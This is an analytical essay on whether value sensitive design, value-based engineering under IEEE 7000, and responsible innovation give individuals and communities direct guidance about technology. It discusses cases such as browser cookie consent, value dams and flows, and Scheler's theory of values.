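# Why value sensitive design, value-based engineering and responsible innovation have given individuals and communities little direct guidance

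## Values in technology and what counts as guidance

Value sensitive design, value-based engineering and responsible innovation are three frameworks for bringing human values into the development of technology. They originated, respectively, in a university lab in Seattle, a business school in Vienna and European research policy, but they share the same basic method of finding out what people care about and shaping the technology accordingly. Professionals do most of the work of identifying these values and nearly all of the work of shaping the technology. A parent choosing a phone for a child, or a congregation wondering whether to stream its services, also has values at stake in a decision, but it is less clear what either would gain from reading this literature.

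Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, define a value broadly as whatever a person or group considers important in life. Their examples include friendship, education and morning tea. Later work on value sensitive design keeps this definition but emphasizes ethics and morality. Value-based engineering defines the term more strictly.

### The neutral tool and its critics

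Miller reports in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that philosophers of technology widely reject the view that technology is neutral and only its uses are good or bad, but that this view remains common among the public and technology developers. The usual example is a knife, which on the neutral view deserves neither blame if somebody murders with it nor credit if somebody uses it to peel an orange for a starving person.

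A technology's design can favour some values over others before anyone uses it. Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe an online office calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail. Even if nobody misuses it, the calendar makes it easy for colleagues to hold one another to account and hard for anyone to keep an appointment private. If the designer had shown only that a person is busy, the calendar would have favoured privacy over accountability.

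Friedman and colleagues take what they call an "interactional" position, in which the features of a technology make some values easier to realise and others harder, but its actual use depends on the goals of the people who have it. A screwdriver, for example, turns screws well, can dig up weeds if necessary, and works poorly as a ladle. On this view, guidance can be useful both to designers, who choose a technology's features, and to users, whose goals affect how it is used.

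Nobody has to intend the effect, either. Winner (1986), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, recalls how disabled people in the United States organised in the 1970s and pointed out that ordinary buses, buildings and sidewalks kept many of them out of public life. Winner attributes this to long neglect rather than to anybody's plan. In the essay's more famous example, Winner says that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over the Long Island parkways to keep out buses, and with them poor and Black passengers bound for the beach. Historians have disputed that story, as Miller notes, but the point about unintended effects does not depend on it.

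The philosopher Joseph Pitt makes a serious case for the neutral view. He asks critics to point to the value in the blueprint of a bridge, and argues that they will find only numbers. Miller replies that an artifact embodies a value if it performs a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. For example, some city benches have high bars that divide them into single seats and stop homeless people from sleeping on them. These benches meet the criterion only if the bars have no other good purpose, and one could argue that the bars also help older people to stand up, so the criterion leaves some cases open. In practice, though, it matters little whether the value is "in" the bench, because somebody chose the bars and that choice affects people looking for a place to sleep.

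### The three frameworks

Batya Friedman began value sensitive design in the 1990s as a way to account for human values throughout the design process, using conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019) traces the method to a 1992 paper and the name to 1996. The book is for researchers, designers, engineers, policy makers and, more loosely, "anyone working at the intersection of technology and society". But the method's working questions are still those of a designer. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) lists among them how to elicit stakeholders' views and how to translate their values into technical decisions.

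Value-based engineering is Sarah Spiekermann's method for turning values into system requirements that an organisation can trace back to their source. It rests on IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021 and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted in 2022. In *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (Technology and Society, 2022), Spiekermann writes that work on the standard began in 2016 from her textbook, which already drew on value sensitive design. She describes the readers the standard serves as "I, the engineer, and I, the manager".

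Responsible innovation has no single founder. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, wrote an influential version, which calls on innovators to anticipate effects, reflect, include the public and respond. They wrote it for the UK Research Councils, which fund public science, and for the scientists these councils support, but argue that it has wider relevance. Von Schomberg (2013), in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*, describes how the term spread through European Union policy and national funding schemes, and concedes that it has no agreed definition.

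### Who could receive guidance, and about what

Different people make different decisions about the same technology. The shared calendar shows how the decisions divide.

| Who | What they decide | With a shared calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | What to build, with which features, and when to withdraw it | Whether colleagues see the full entry or only "busy" |
| Deploying organisation | What to buy, on what terms, and when to replace it | Which calendar the staff will have |
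| User | Whether to use it, how, and when to stop | Whether to mark a medical appointment private |
| Community | Whether to adopt it together, under what rules, and when to drop it | Whether a congregation runs its volunteer rota on it |
| Indirect stakeholder | Often nothing about the technology itself, only whether and how to object | What to do on learning that a colleague's client list is visible, with one's own name on it |

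"Designer" here means anyone who shapes a technology before release, including product managers and researchers. The deploying organisation is often the buyer, called the "acquirer" in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of IEEE 7000. A community is a group that can decide together, such as a neighbourhood or a parents' association.

Winner distinguishes "yes or no" choices about whether to adopt a technology from choices about its features once the decision to adopt it has been made. Users and communities mostly face the first kind and designers the second, but communities sometimes face the second too. For example, residents can still fight over a power line's route after a utility has won permission to build it.

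The last row of the table depends on a distinction that value sensitive design made central. Direct stakeholders interact with a system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected by the system without interacting with either. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records. Insurance companies, hospitals, doctors and nurses are direct stakeholders, while patients are indirect stakeholders whom designers have often neglected. One person can be both, such as an urban planner who uses simulation software to compare transport plans for the city where they live.

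People who interact directly with a system do not always control how it is used. An assembly-line worker may use a machine all day and have no say in whether or how to use it. In the table, a user is someone with a decision to make, so this worker is a direct stakeholder but hardly a user in that sense.

Winner's history of the mechanical tomato harvester shows that a technology can harm people who have no part in decisions about it. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, and growers who could afford more than $50,000 for each one bought it. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The field hands who lost those jobs had no decisions to make about the harvester that anyone could have advised them on. Attorneys for a legal assistance group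 sued the university on behalf of farm workers and others, arguing that it was spending public money to benefit a few private interests. Useful guidance for indirect stakeholders may therefore have to be about complaint, bargaining or law.

### A test of direct guidance

Almost any writer on technology can claim to help the public somehow, so the word "guidance" needs limits. Advice counts as direct guidance for a person or group if it meets four conditions:

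1. It names its addressee.
2. It concerns a decision that the addressee faces.
3. It gives steps or criteria that the addressee can apply.
4. It needs only means that the addressee has.

"Technology should respect privacy" fails the first and third conditions. This advice to office workers meets all four: "If your employer's calendar shows entries to everyone, mark as private anything you would not pin to the noticeboard. If it has no private setting, write 'busy'." Following it takes only a keyboard and a moment's thought.

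The fourth condition matters most. ISO/IEC/IEEE state that their process is most effective when top management takes responsibility for the product, and easier to apply when the organisation commits enough time and resources to defining ethical requirements. Unlike a company, a family cannot arrange this, even if it is willing to read the standard.

The test does not measure whether advice works, so a clear, well-addressed, practicable instruction may pass and still be a bad one. The test also does not require advice to tell people what to decide. Northeastern University's *What Is VSD*, a teaching page for computing students, offers to help "practitioners like you" but also says that value sensitive design "does not tell you what decisions to make". Students still get a way to find the choices that involve values and work through them. That is enough to satisfy the third condition, and it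 would be unfair to ask more of advice to users.

Even engineers who have guidance as members of a project team can lack it as individuals. ISO/IEC/IEEE give engineers on a project team a detailed process to follow, but disclaim any ethical guidance for individual engineers' personal judgements about their work and any advice to whistleblowers. An engineer on such a project therefore has direct guidance on drawing out stakeholders' values but none on what to do if a manager suppresses the findings.

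ISO/IEC/IEEE observe that consumers can be unaware of the ethical considerations in the products they use, and infer that manufacturers and engineers must examine those considerations rigorously. One could equally infer that somebody should tell consumers about them.

The Security Cards, a value sensitive design toolkit for thinking about security threats, are a borderline case of guidance for individuals and communities. According to *About VSD*, an online summary of the approach, middle school students have used them, as have product designers and engineering undergraduates. A classroom exercise with a design toolkit falls short of advice on whether to install an app, but it suggests that the materials can be used outside the professions, which is a reason not to assume that users and communities get nothing.

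### Being asked and being told

All three frameworks give people outside the design team some chance to say what matters to them. This is consultation rather than guidance, because the information goes from those people to the designers.

Friedman and colleagues describe a study in which a camera pointed at a public plaza sent live pictures to a large screen in an office. The researchers recognised that people crossing the plaza were indirect stakeholders who did not know they were on display. They surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. More women than men expressed concern about the invasion of privacy, whether the pictures were to go to a nearby office or to Tokyo. Friedman and colleagues concluded that future designs should respond to the different ways in which men and women may perceive harm. This is careful work, and its lesson is for designers. The survey gave passers-by a chance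 to say they disliked the camera, but a survey is a poor way to tell people how to find out who runs such a camera or whom to ask to take it down.

In a smaller example, from their advice on interviewing, they imagine an older person reacting to video surveillance at home. The person does not mind the family knowing that somebody is visiting but does not want them to know who. Asked why, the person explains that it might be a new friend and is none of the family's business. The interviewer has uncovered a value tension, a conflict between the family's wish to know that their relative is well and the relative's wish to control what they learn. Talking about it may help the older person see the matter more clearly, but direct guidance would address the decisions that person still has to make: whether to accept the camera, ask for a less revealing device or refuse, and what to tell the children.

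People can also benefit without receiving any guidance. Friedman and colleagues report that in 1999, as in 1995, the two main web browsers by default accepted all cookies, which are small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor. A designer who changes that default protects people who have never heard of cookies. A value sensitive analysis might also find a better alternative to a proposed technical protocol, which would give citizens and advocacy groups a stronger argument against anyone who called the original the only reasonable choice. A shortage of direct guidance therefore does not prove that a framework has failed the public, though whether it makes sense to put designers first is a separate question.

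### Two meanings of individual practice

Claims that a framework "changes practice at the individual level" conflate what professionals do at work with what users do. An engineer who has learned the method might interview different people, write a privacy requirement into the specification or argue with a manager about it. A user might change a cookie setting, turn down an app or give up a device.

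A technology and the way people use it can change independently. When a browser maker blocks cookies by default, users' experience changes although they do nothing new, and users can learn to refuse cookies while browser makers carry on as before. An organisation's declaration does not show that either change has happened. ISO/IEC/IEEE acknowledge that following their standard cannot guarantee an ethical system, because the result depends on the moral capabilities and choices of the people who apply it and on the organisation's commitment to act on those people's recommendations. Friedman and colleagues likewise urge researchers to check what people do against what they say they do.

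The evidence for the two meanings of guidance therefore has to be reported separately. Experiments with designers and observations of professionals at work are relevant to the first. Evidence for the second has to come from studies of whether people acted on advice they received about technologies in their own lives.

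## Value sensitive design and the part it gives to users

Value sensitive design (VSD) combines three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whose values are at stake and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation they study people, and in a technical one they study or build the technology. They can start with any of the three and usually move back and forth between them. Friedman, Kahn and Borning illustrate the process with a project on browser cookies that Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and others began in 1999. The project is a good case for judging what VSD offers users because it set out to help them make decisions about cookies.

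### The three investigations

Designers do much of a conceptual investigation at their desks. They ask who the direct and indirect stakeholders are, how the technology might help or harm them, and how to trade off one value against another. They work through these questions by reflecting, reading philosophy and sometimes consulting ethicists or lawyers. According to Friedman and Hendry, the work ranges from "relatively cursory armchair analyses" to thorough studies by an interdisciplinary team. It produces a list of stakeholders, the benefits and harms each group can expect, and a working definition of each key value, which should be a few sentences long.

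In the cookie project the key value was informed consent. The team drew on the Belmont Report, a set of American guidelines for protecting research participants, to define it by five criteria. A website should disclose the likely benefits and harms, and the user should understand them. The user should also be free from pressure, be capable of consenting, and have a clear chance to accept or decline, and to withdraw later. Users did not write this definition, though there was evidence they wanted something like it. Friedman, Kahn and Borning cite a Harris poll from 2000 in which 88% of users wanted websites to get their consent before collecting identifying information. According to a government report from the same year, 59% of the sites collecting such information neither told users nor asked them.

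For the technical investigation, the team first assessed successive versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, from 1995 to 1999, against the five criteria. Cookies had become more visible over those years and users had more ways to refuse them, but the browsers still gave users no information about the harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring. Internet Explorer users who wanted to refuse third-party cookies had to decline them one at a time. The team then modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape, by adding a sidebar that listed each cookie as a site set it. Third-party cookies appeared in red and the rest in green, and users could click on an entry to open the controls for that cookie.

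Users usually take part through empirical investigations. Designers may interview, survey or observe them, or measure their heart rates, to learn how they understand a value and which value they put first when two conflict. Trials of the new cookie controls led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. People who must answer many trivial requests may stop paying attention before a serious one arrives, or they may give up and accept everything automatically.

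Users were fairly influential as test participants in this project, since the trials changed the team's definition of informed consent as well as the screen layout. The team still chose the criteria and the features to meet them. But the sidebar itself comes close to direct guidance, because it gave users information about a decision while they were facing it and put the controls within reach. VSD can therefore guide users by means of the products it shapes, although in this case the guidance covered only cookies and reached only people who installed the modified software.

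An empirical investigation does not have to involve users. Friedman and Hendry describe a 2018 project by Mok and Hyysalo on whether to put solar panels on the roof of the Dipoli, a heritage building at Aalto University in Finland. For the empirical work, the researchers used architectural reviews and interviewed architects. These experts supplied criteria such as "preservation yet modernization", which the researchers used when trying out prototype panels on the roof. Relying on experts may have been the right choice for a question about a protected roofline, but it means that a project can complete all three investigations without asking the people who use the building.

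### Stakeholders, stories and cards

Friedman and colleagues describe 14 methods that fit into these investigations, and the later book describes 17. Stakeholder analysis often comes early. Designers list as many groups of indirect stakeholders as they can think of, then prioritize groups that the technology affects strongly, especially where a moral issue arises, and large groups that it affects somewhat. They should explain why they include or leave out a group. In a project on a mobile app for bus passengers, the analysis identified the drivers, who would never use the app but whose work it would affect. Designers should consider the groups they list, but those groups don't get a vote, and Friedman and Hendry acknowledge that VSD has not explicitly addressed differences in power among stakeholders.

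A value scenario is a short story about a technology in use. Unlike the scenarios designers ordinarily write, it covers widespread and long-term use and includes people who never chose the technology. Designers can write these stories themselves. Researchers wrote about twenty on phone apps for monitoring teenagers before they consulted any families. Designers can also ask other people to write them. In 2011 Woelfer and colleagues asked homeless young people, service providers, police officers and other community members to write about how a mobile phone could help keep a homeless young person safe.

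Friedman and colleagues quote the answers, which were blunt. One young man would use his phone to record police officers who harassed him. Another doubted that phones kept anyone safe, because a person who called the police about a crime might later get beaten up for it. A young woman wrote that dangerous drivers are less likely to pick up a hitchhiker who is holding a phone to her ear.

Her answer is practical advice about a decision that homeless young people face, and following it takes only a phone, even one that doesn't work. Whether or not the advice is good, it would pass the test of direct guidance if it had an addressee. The researchers instead analysed the stories for considerations that matter in designing phones, such as the type of situation and the functions a phone would need. That was the study's purpose, but it shows how a method for eliciting values can collect users' advice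 to one another and pass it on to designers.

Yoo and colleagues gave a similar group a larger role in 2013. Homeless young people, service providers and police officers built model phones from paper, clay and other craft materials. Each participant or team then took one of eleven stories from the earlier study and either revised the design to deal with it or explained why it needed no change. One design by homeless young people, which Friedman and Hendry reproduce, was a flying robot that warned its owner when the police were coming. The police officers designed a rugged wearable phone with a camera and screen for talking to health workers and service providers. The contrast between these designs probably reveals more about the value tension between the young people and the police than a survey question would have. The participants were co-designers, but the researchers still set the task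 and chose the stories.

Co-design can also involve very few people. In a 2011 project, Azenkot and colleagues interviewed six blind and seven deaf-blind adults about public transport and found that they valued independence most. The team built GoBraille, which sends bus arrival times and details of bus stops to a portable Braille display, and worked on the deaf-blind version with one deaf-blind person. All ten blind participants in the user studies found that it increased their independence. The team gave them no advice about travelling, but GoBraille let them find out when the bus was due without looking for a stranger to ask, which is arguably more valuable than advice.

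The Envisioning Cards are the most portable of the methods. The set has 32 cards, four of them blank for users to fill in. Each of the others has a picture, a theme and a short design activity, and the themes fall under four headings: stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness. The activity on one card, for example, is to consider how the same person can be a direct stakeholder at some times and an indirect one at others. Design teams have used the cards to criticise their own plans, and the cards helped participants who were not designers in the workshop on phones for homeless young people. According to *About VSD*, they have also aided the design of national health care systems in East Africa. But the book by Friedman and Hendry lists as open questions how to measure the cards' effectiveness and whether design teams would consider the same values without them.

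### Value dams and flows

Designers eventually have to choose among options that some people like and others dislike, and the value dams and flows method gives them a rule for choosing. They first remove any option that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to (a value dam). They then give prominence to the remaining options that a good percentage find appealing (value flows). Friedman and colleagues report that projects have set the threshold for a dam at around 7–10%, and call the right figure an open research question.

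Suppose a company asks its 200 employees about four options for a shared calendar. It sets the dam at 8%, or 16 people, and counts an option as a flow if at least half the staff like it. These numbers are invented.

| Option | Strongly object | Find it appealing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees full entries | 46 (23%) | 120 (60%) | Dam, removed |
| Everyone sees only "busy" | 6 (3%) | 130 (65%) | Flow, given prominence |
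| Entries show where each person is | 18 (9%) | 110 (55%) | Dam, removed |
| Calendar proposes meeting times | 8 (4%) | 70 (35%) | Neither, team decides |

If the staff had voted yes or no on each option, the first would have passed with 60% support. The method removes it because 46 people strongly object, partly on the practical ground that a few determined opponents can keep a workplace from adopting a new system. Users can therefore do more than comment, since enough of them together have something like a veto.

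But the designers decide how strong that veto is by setting the threshold. With a threshold of 10%, or 20 people, the location feature would survive and become a flow. The designers also choose the options and decide whom to ask, and clients named in the entries are not on the staff list. Small groups with a great deal to lose can fall below any threshold in the usual range. If ten employees had violent former partners and were the only people to object strongly to showing locations, they would make up 5% of the staff, and the feature would go ahead.

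The method came from a project at a large software company. Jessica Miller, Friedman and colleagues (2007) worked on CodeCOOP, a shared store of code and knowledge where employees could ask questions and post contributions. Employees had to reveal something about themselves to take part. A useful contribution could improve someone's reputation, and a silly question could damage it. People also wanted both privacy and some awareness of what others were doing.

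The team studied these concerns before building the system. It applied dams and flows to technical features, such as anonymous posting and feedback on how often colleagues used a contribution, and to company policy, such as whether contributions should count in annual performance reviews. Friedman and colleagues emphasise that features and policies worked together to protect the reputations of those who asked questions and those who contributed. An anonymous question box is less reassuring to employees if a manager can count the questions during performance reviews. Employees supplied the objections and preferences, while the design team and management decided on the features and policies.

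Janet Davis later compared CodeCOOP with BlueReach, another company's tool for sharing knowledge. BlueReach's designers had seen reputation only as a reason for employees to share knowledge. After a disappointing launch, they discovered that fear of looking foolish kept people away. CodeCOOP's deployment apparently went well. The comparison is encouraging for asking early, but Davis trained in Friedman's lab, and two projects at different companies cannot show that the method made the difference.

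Researchers have since used dams and flows with patients who have implanted cardiac devices. These devices communicate wirelessly, so they need protection from attackers, but emergency staff must still be able to access them. In 2010 Denning and colleagues showed patients deliberately rough mock-ups of possible solutions, including a bracelet bearing a password, a barcode tattoo and a tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light. The team then set aside the approaches that patients found objectionable. As test participants, the patients could influence which solutions were rejected, but they could respond only to ideas the researchers had already thought of.

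### Whose values count

Designers who ask people what matters to them still need some idea of what to listen for, and early VSD offered a list of twelve values: privacy, property, informed consent, autonomy, accountability, trust, human welfare, freedom from bias, identity, calmness, environmental sustainability and universal usability, meaning that everybody can use information technology successfully. Friedman, Kahn and Borning called the list incomplete but held that certain values are universal even though cultures express them differently. They noted that Inuit families living in an igloo have conventions that ensure some forms of privacy without separate rooms.

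Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche objected in 2009 that a ready-made list of values favours those that researchers already study and may blind them to others that people hold. They preferred to start by interviewing people, using photographs so that participants could steer the conversation. Borning had co-written the account that claimed universal values, but in 2012 he and Muller took up the criticism. They warned that people who believe in universal values may come to think that their own group is the keeper of those values and should impose them on others. They recommended that VSD take no position on whether values are universal, but thought lists could still be useful as prompts, provided that readers knew who had drawn them up, in this case well-off Western academics.

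Friedman and Hendry largely accept this criticism. They agree that a list can give some values and some groups an unfair advantage, but argue that without one every project would have to start from nothing, and that a list can help people raise the subject in workplaces where nobody talks about values. They also say that the word "they" was ambiguous in a 2003 chapter's claim to resources, and that it meant human values in general. The draft that Friedman, Kahn and Borning wrote the same year is harder to read that way, because it makes the claim for the twelve listed values. The critics therefore had a basis for their objection, though the position has since softened.

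Other critics think VSD is too open. Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that it gives designers no way to tell a genuine moral value from a preference or a whim, and so no principled basis for deciding which values to support. In the invented calendar survey, a colour scheme that eighteen employees detested would reach the dam's threshold and be dropped, while the objections of the ten who feared for their safety would fall short of it. Counting objections doesn't show that the one about safety is more serious. To judge that, designers need a view about what people owe one another, and Manders-Huits wanted them to choose an ethical theory and state it.

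Friedman and Hendry reply that moral philosophers will not settle their disagreements soon and that designers have to work in the meantime. VSD therefore prescribes no single theory, and each project can bring its own. Van Wynsberghe, for instance, used care ethics, which centres on relationships and responsibilities, to develop criteria for robots that look after elderly people. Cummings used just war theory in designing the interface of a missile system. Friedman and Hendry argue that VSD is not neutral even without such a theory, because designers who must identify everyone affected and face the conflicts among them will end up thinking about well-being, dignity and justice.

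The first part of this reply is reasonable, at least for a research project with time to choose a theory and someone who knows the available ones. The second part is weaker. Friedman and Hendry support it with what they call an "idealized account" of a design team at work, but a real team could identify everyone affected, discuss every conflict and then do what earns the most money.

### What a user could borrow

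Because VSD does not rank values, an older person with a camera at home can use it to identify a conflict between privacy and the family's peace of mind, but not to determine which matters more. VSD leaves that decision to each project, so it offers no answer to users, who have no project of their own.

Openness explains only part of the shortage of guidance for users, because VSD does give designers concrete advice. Friedman and colleagues recommend that any protocol that releases information should include a way to turn the release off, and that the people concerned should be able to feel confident that it is off. This advice is easy to adapt for a shopper: "Before you buy a device with a camera or microphone, find out how to switch it off and how you will know that it is off." The shopper's version depends on the same value and needs no additional ethical theory.

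Katherine Deibel's 2011 research on adults with reading disabilities such as dyslexia shows the same pattern. One of the ten adults she interviewed would use assistive technology at home but never at work, because employers who learn that someone is dyslexic "end up treating you differently". Deibel drew ten recommendations for designers from her findings, including one to help users control what their technology reveals about them. Better software could spare people some awkward moments, but the interviewee still had to decide whether to tell an employer. The same research could have been used to write recommendations for employees in that position.

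Several of the methods need no design team, though somebody would have to rewrite the instructions. The criteria for informed consent convert easily into questions a person can ask before accepting an app's terms: what does it collect, what could go wrong, can I refuse and still use it, and can I change my mind later? Stakeholder analysis and value scenarios suit groups and need only paper and an evening. A congregation thinking about streaming its services could list the people who would watch and the people who would appear on screen without having chosen to, such as visitors and children in the choir. Members could then write a page about an ordinary Sunday five years later, when recordings of every service are online and anyone can search them.

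Such a group cannot do much of a technical investigation or change the streaming software, but it can write its own rules. Friedman and colleagues say that dams and flows can be applied to policies as well as to technology, so the congregation could propose rules to its members, such as keeping the camera on the pulpit or deleting recordings after a week. But in a committee of ten, one person is 10% of the membership, so a single strong objection is enough to make a dam, and any member can block any proposal. Some congregations already work that way, while others would need a higher threshold, which their members would have to choose themselves.

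## Value-based engineering and the IEEE 7000 standard

VSD lets each project choose its methods and ethical theory, while value-based engineering (VBE) prescribes both. In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) praise VSD for its more than 200 case studies, but argue that it never gave companies a process they could follow consistently from a value to a finished feature. Their process follows the IEEE 7000 standard, and they take their concept of value from the German philosopher Max Scheler (1874–1928). VBE gives much more definite guidance than VSD, but nearly all of it is for companies.

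### The five processes

A project begins with a stage called "concept of operations and context exploration", in which a team of product managers and engineers describes how the product should work for its users, where they will use it and whom it will affect. The team also maps the flow of data, including to outside companies, and considers whether the plan is legally, socially and environmentally feasible.

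In ethical values elicitation and prioritization, stakeholder representatives, who should include critics of the product, say which values it could promote or harm. A specialist called the Value Lead helps sort the answers into clusters, each around one core value, and the organisation's leaders rank the clusters in consultation with the representatives. The standard gives seven criteria for the ranking. For example, the organisation should not use people merely as a means, and its leaders should be able to take personal responsibility for the order they choose.

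Ethical requirements definition turns the ranked values into tasks. An ethical value requirement is a statement of what the product or the organisation must do to serve a value, and engineers derive technical requirements from it. Technical requirements may not be enough to serve the value. Spiekermann and Winkler describe a shop's app with a big green button that lets older customers call for help. The button helps only if the shop hires enough staff to answer.

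The next step is ethical risk-based design, in which engineers identify what could stop the product from meeting each requirement and choose a safeguard, or "control", against each threat. *The 10 Principles of Value-based Engineering* (Spiekermann, 2023) goes further than the standard here by recommending a full impact assessment where the stakes are especially high, as with patients' health.

Transparency management runs alongside the other four processes. The team keeps a Value Register, a numbered record that links each core value to the requirements and controls that serve it. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) recommend that executives sign the ranking by name and that engineers sign for the risks they accept. They note that at Volkswagen it took months to establish who had decided to build software that misstated the cars' emissions.

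| Process | Input | Output | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations and context exploration | A product idea | A description of the product, its settings, stakeholders and data flows | Product managers and engineers |
| Ethical values elicitation and prioritization | The description and stakeholders' answers | Ranked clusters of core values | Value Lead, stakeholder representatives, top management |
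| Ethical requirements definition | The ranked clusters, with relevant law and research | Ethical value requirements and system requirements | Value Lead, engineers, managers |
| Ethical risk-based design | The requirements and the threats to them | A design with controls against the threats | Engineers, Risk Lead |
| Transparency management | Findings and decisions from the other processes | The Value Register and a public statement of priorities | Transparency Manager, with executives and engineers signing |

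The table includes the Risk Lead and Transparency Manager based on their titles. *Roles in ethical-software-engineering (ESE)*, an online guide for software teams, lists five more roles from the standard: Top Management Champion, Senior Product Manager, System Expert, Moderator and User Advocate, who is also a member of the project team.

### Three questions for finding values

VBE doesn't simply ask stakeholders what they want. It puts three questions to them, each from a different tradition in moral philosophy:

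1. Utilitarianism: what would the product help or harm if very many people used it?
2. Virtue ethics: what would such use do to people's character in the long run?
3. Duty ethics: which of your own principles does the product affect that are so important that society ought to preserve them?

Spiekermann stresses widespread use because many harms appear only when a product has many users or dominates its market. For example, one person checking a phone at dinner is a minor annoyance, but a society may lose a habit of conversation if everyone does it.

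Spiekermann and Winkler tried the questions with a telemedicine start-up. Patients would talk to a general practitioner by video, and the practitioner could refer them to specialists whom other doctors had rated highly. The company's business plan mentioned 12 values, including efficiency and convenience. Stakeholder representatives who answered the three questions listed 253 possible positive effects and 214 negative ones. Sorting these into 14 clusters took several days.

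The virtue question produced the most original answers. Doctors who rated one another might become competitive, greedy or dishonest, and patients might lie on a video call to get a sick note. A conventional business plan could easily miss these plausible worries. But the case can't show how much of the longer list came from the questions rather than from asking more people and giving them more time. Controlled experiments can test that better.

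All three questions come from Western philosophy, although the standard is meant for use everywhere. Spiekermann and Winkler reply that other traditions also have ideals of good character, such as the *junzi* in Confucian ethics, and that every culture has duties it values. VBE adds a fourth question based on the philosophical or spiritual tradition of the place where people will use the product. This is a reasonable remedy if someone on the team knows the tradition well enough to ask a good question.

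Spiekermann advises teams not to start from a ready-made list of values, for much the same reason as VSD's critics. In one exercise, students assessed a system that tracked older customers' locations in a fashion shop. Students who had read a list of values that included privacy identified privacy as the main concern. Another group, who had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, concluded that the system's most important value was helpfulness. The exercise fits the advice but is weak evidence for it, because the visit alone could explain the result.

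### From privacy to a body outline

The most distinctive part of VBE is the chain from a value to a technical feature. *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering* (Winkler, 2023) uses the standard's example of full-body scanners at airports. Winkler was Spiekermann's doctoral student and helped to write the standard, but he is willing to criticise it.

| Link in the chain | In the airport scanner |
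|---|---|
| Core value | Privacy |
| Value quality | Passengers' figures stay hidden |
| Ethical value requirement | The system protects the privacy of passengers' body images |
| System requirement | The screen shows suspicious items on a generic body outline |

A core value matters for its own sake and is central to the product. A value quality ("value demonstrator" in the standard) is a particular way the product can serve or undermine the core value. People can follow the chain in both directions, so if a manager later suggests replacing the outline with a detailed image, the team can look up which value the outline protects.

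Winkler considers the last link too vague to build from. An engineer would still need to know, for example, how much metal should set off an alert. ISO/IEC/IEEE also offer no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy, so engineers have to work out much of this themselves.

A team can also follow the chain correctly and still miss an important value. Spiekermann recalls that the scanners with a generic outline still made passengers stand with their legs apart and their hands up, like suspects under arrest. She believes this loss of dignity hurt the product in Europe, where a competitor introduced a scanner that let passengers keep their hands down. She offers no sales figures, but the example shows why the list of core values matters, since a team that had put only privacy at the top of the chain would have had no reason to change the posture.

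Passengers gain from either improvement, but the chain doesn't help them decide whether to go through the scanner or ask for another kind of search.

The ranking of values can change the whole product. In the telemedicine case, Spiekermann and Winkler discussed the 14 value clusters with the chief executive. They recommended putting knowledge first, which would have made the service a place for doctors to help one another with difficult diagnoses. The chief executive preferred equality, by which he meant that patients should be able to reach good specialists regardless of money or insurance. That choice led to different requirements. For instance, one way to prevent bias against uninsured patients was to hide their insurance status from the doctor on the call.

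The company then spent another year in talks with doctors' associations, which declined to cooperate, and the chief executive gave up on ranking doctors. Stakeholders had warned that the service needed the profession's support, which counts in favour of the analysis. However, the account comes from the people whose recommendation he had turned down, and nobody knows whether the doctors would have preferred the version they recommended. The extensive consultation also did not change who made the decision. VBE says that executives should not impose a ranking without stakeholders' true consent, but patients have no way to enforce this.

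### Scheler's theory of values

In VBE, a positive value is something worth wanting, and it exists whether or not anyone wants it. Spiekermann and Winkler compare values to the principles of geometry, which don't depend on people's opinions. On this view, a chief executive who thinks privacy is outdated is wrong, and his opinion doesn't change the value of privacy.

According to Scheler, people become aware of values through feeling. Positive values attract them, and negative ones, such as dishonesty, repel them. Objects can carry values too. A messaging service carries the value of security if it has a feature such as encryption. VBE calls such a feature a "value disposition". Winkler thinks this account closes a gap in VSD, which has no theory of how the things people care about connect to the properties of a machine.

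Proponents of VBE also think Scheler helps with the main objection to VSD, that it offers no way to tell a moral value from a mere preference. Winkler imagines a map app whose users want to keep their locations private. Some might be stalkers or thieves, and others organising against a repressive government. He argues that VSD's methods can show that they all want privacy, but not whether the app should give it to them.

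Scheler's theory gives a basis for judgement by ranking values. A value is higher if it lasts longer, is harder to divide, depends less on other values, gives deeper satisfaction and depends less on any particular thing that carries it. The examples in IEEE 7000 put happiness above convenience and dignity above amusement. In the telemedicine case, Spiekermann and Winkler rank respect between doctors above efficiency, because one can always ask what efficiency is good for. The same reasoning would put safety first in the invented calendar survey, where a colour scheme drew more objections than a threat to ten employees' safety.

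The ranking is less helpful in harder cases. Privacy is a positive value even for a stalker, so Scheler's theory doesn't by itself settle what the map app should do. The question about harms is more useful there. The ranking is also hard to apply to the camera in the older person's home. Privacy would rank above the family's convenience, but the family wants to know that their relative is safe, and it isn't obvious that privacy lasts longer or satisfies more deeply than that knowledge.

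A more basic objection is that a company that adopts VBE takes a side, perhaps without noticing, in a long philosophical dispute about whether values exist independently of the people who hold them. If two stakeholders have opposite feelings about a product, Scheler's theory implies that at least one of them may be misperceiving its value, but it gives no agreed way to find out which, whereas people can find mistakes in geometry by checking the proof.

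Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledge much of the difficulty. They write that people's perception of values varies greatly with training, experience and preference, and they describe human values as "contextually malleable phenomena", which fits badly with the comparison to geometry. In response, they recommend judging a product by people's accounts of their experience with it, and judging engineers by their documented effort to serve the values they had identified. Such a record is good evidence that the engineers cared, but much weaker evidence that they were right.

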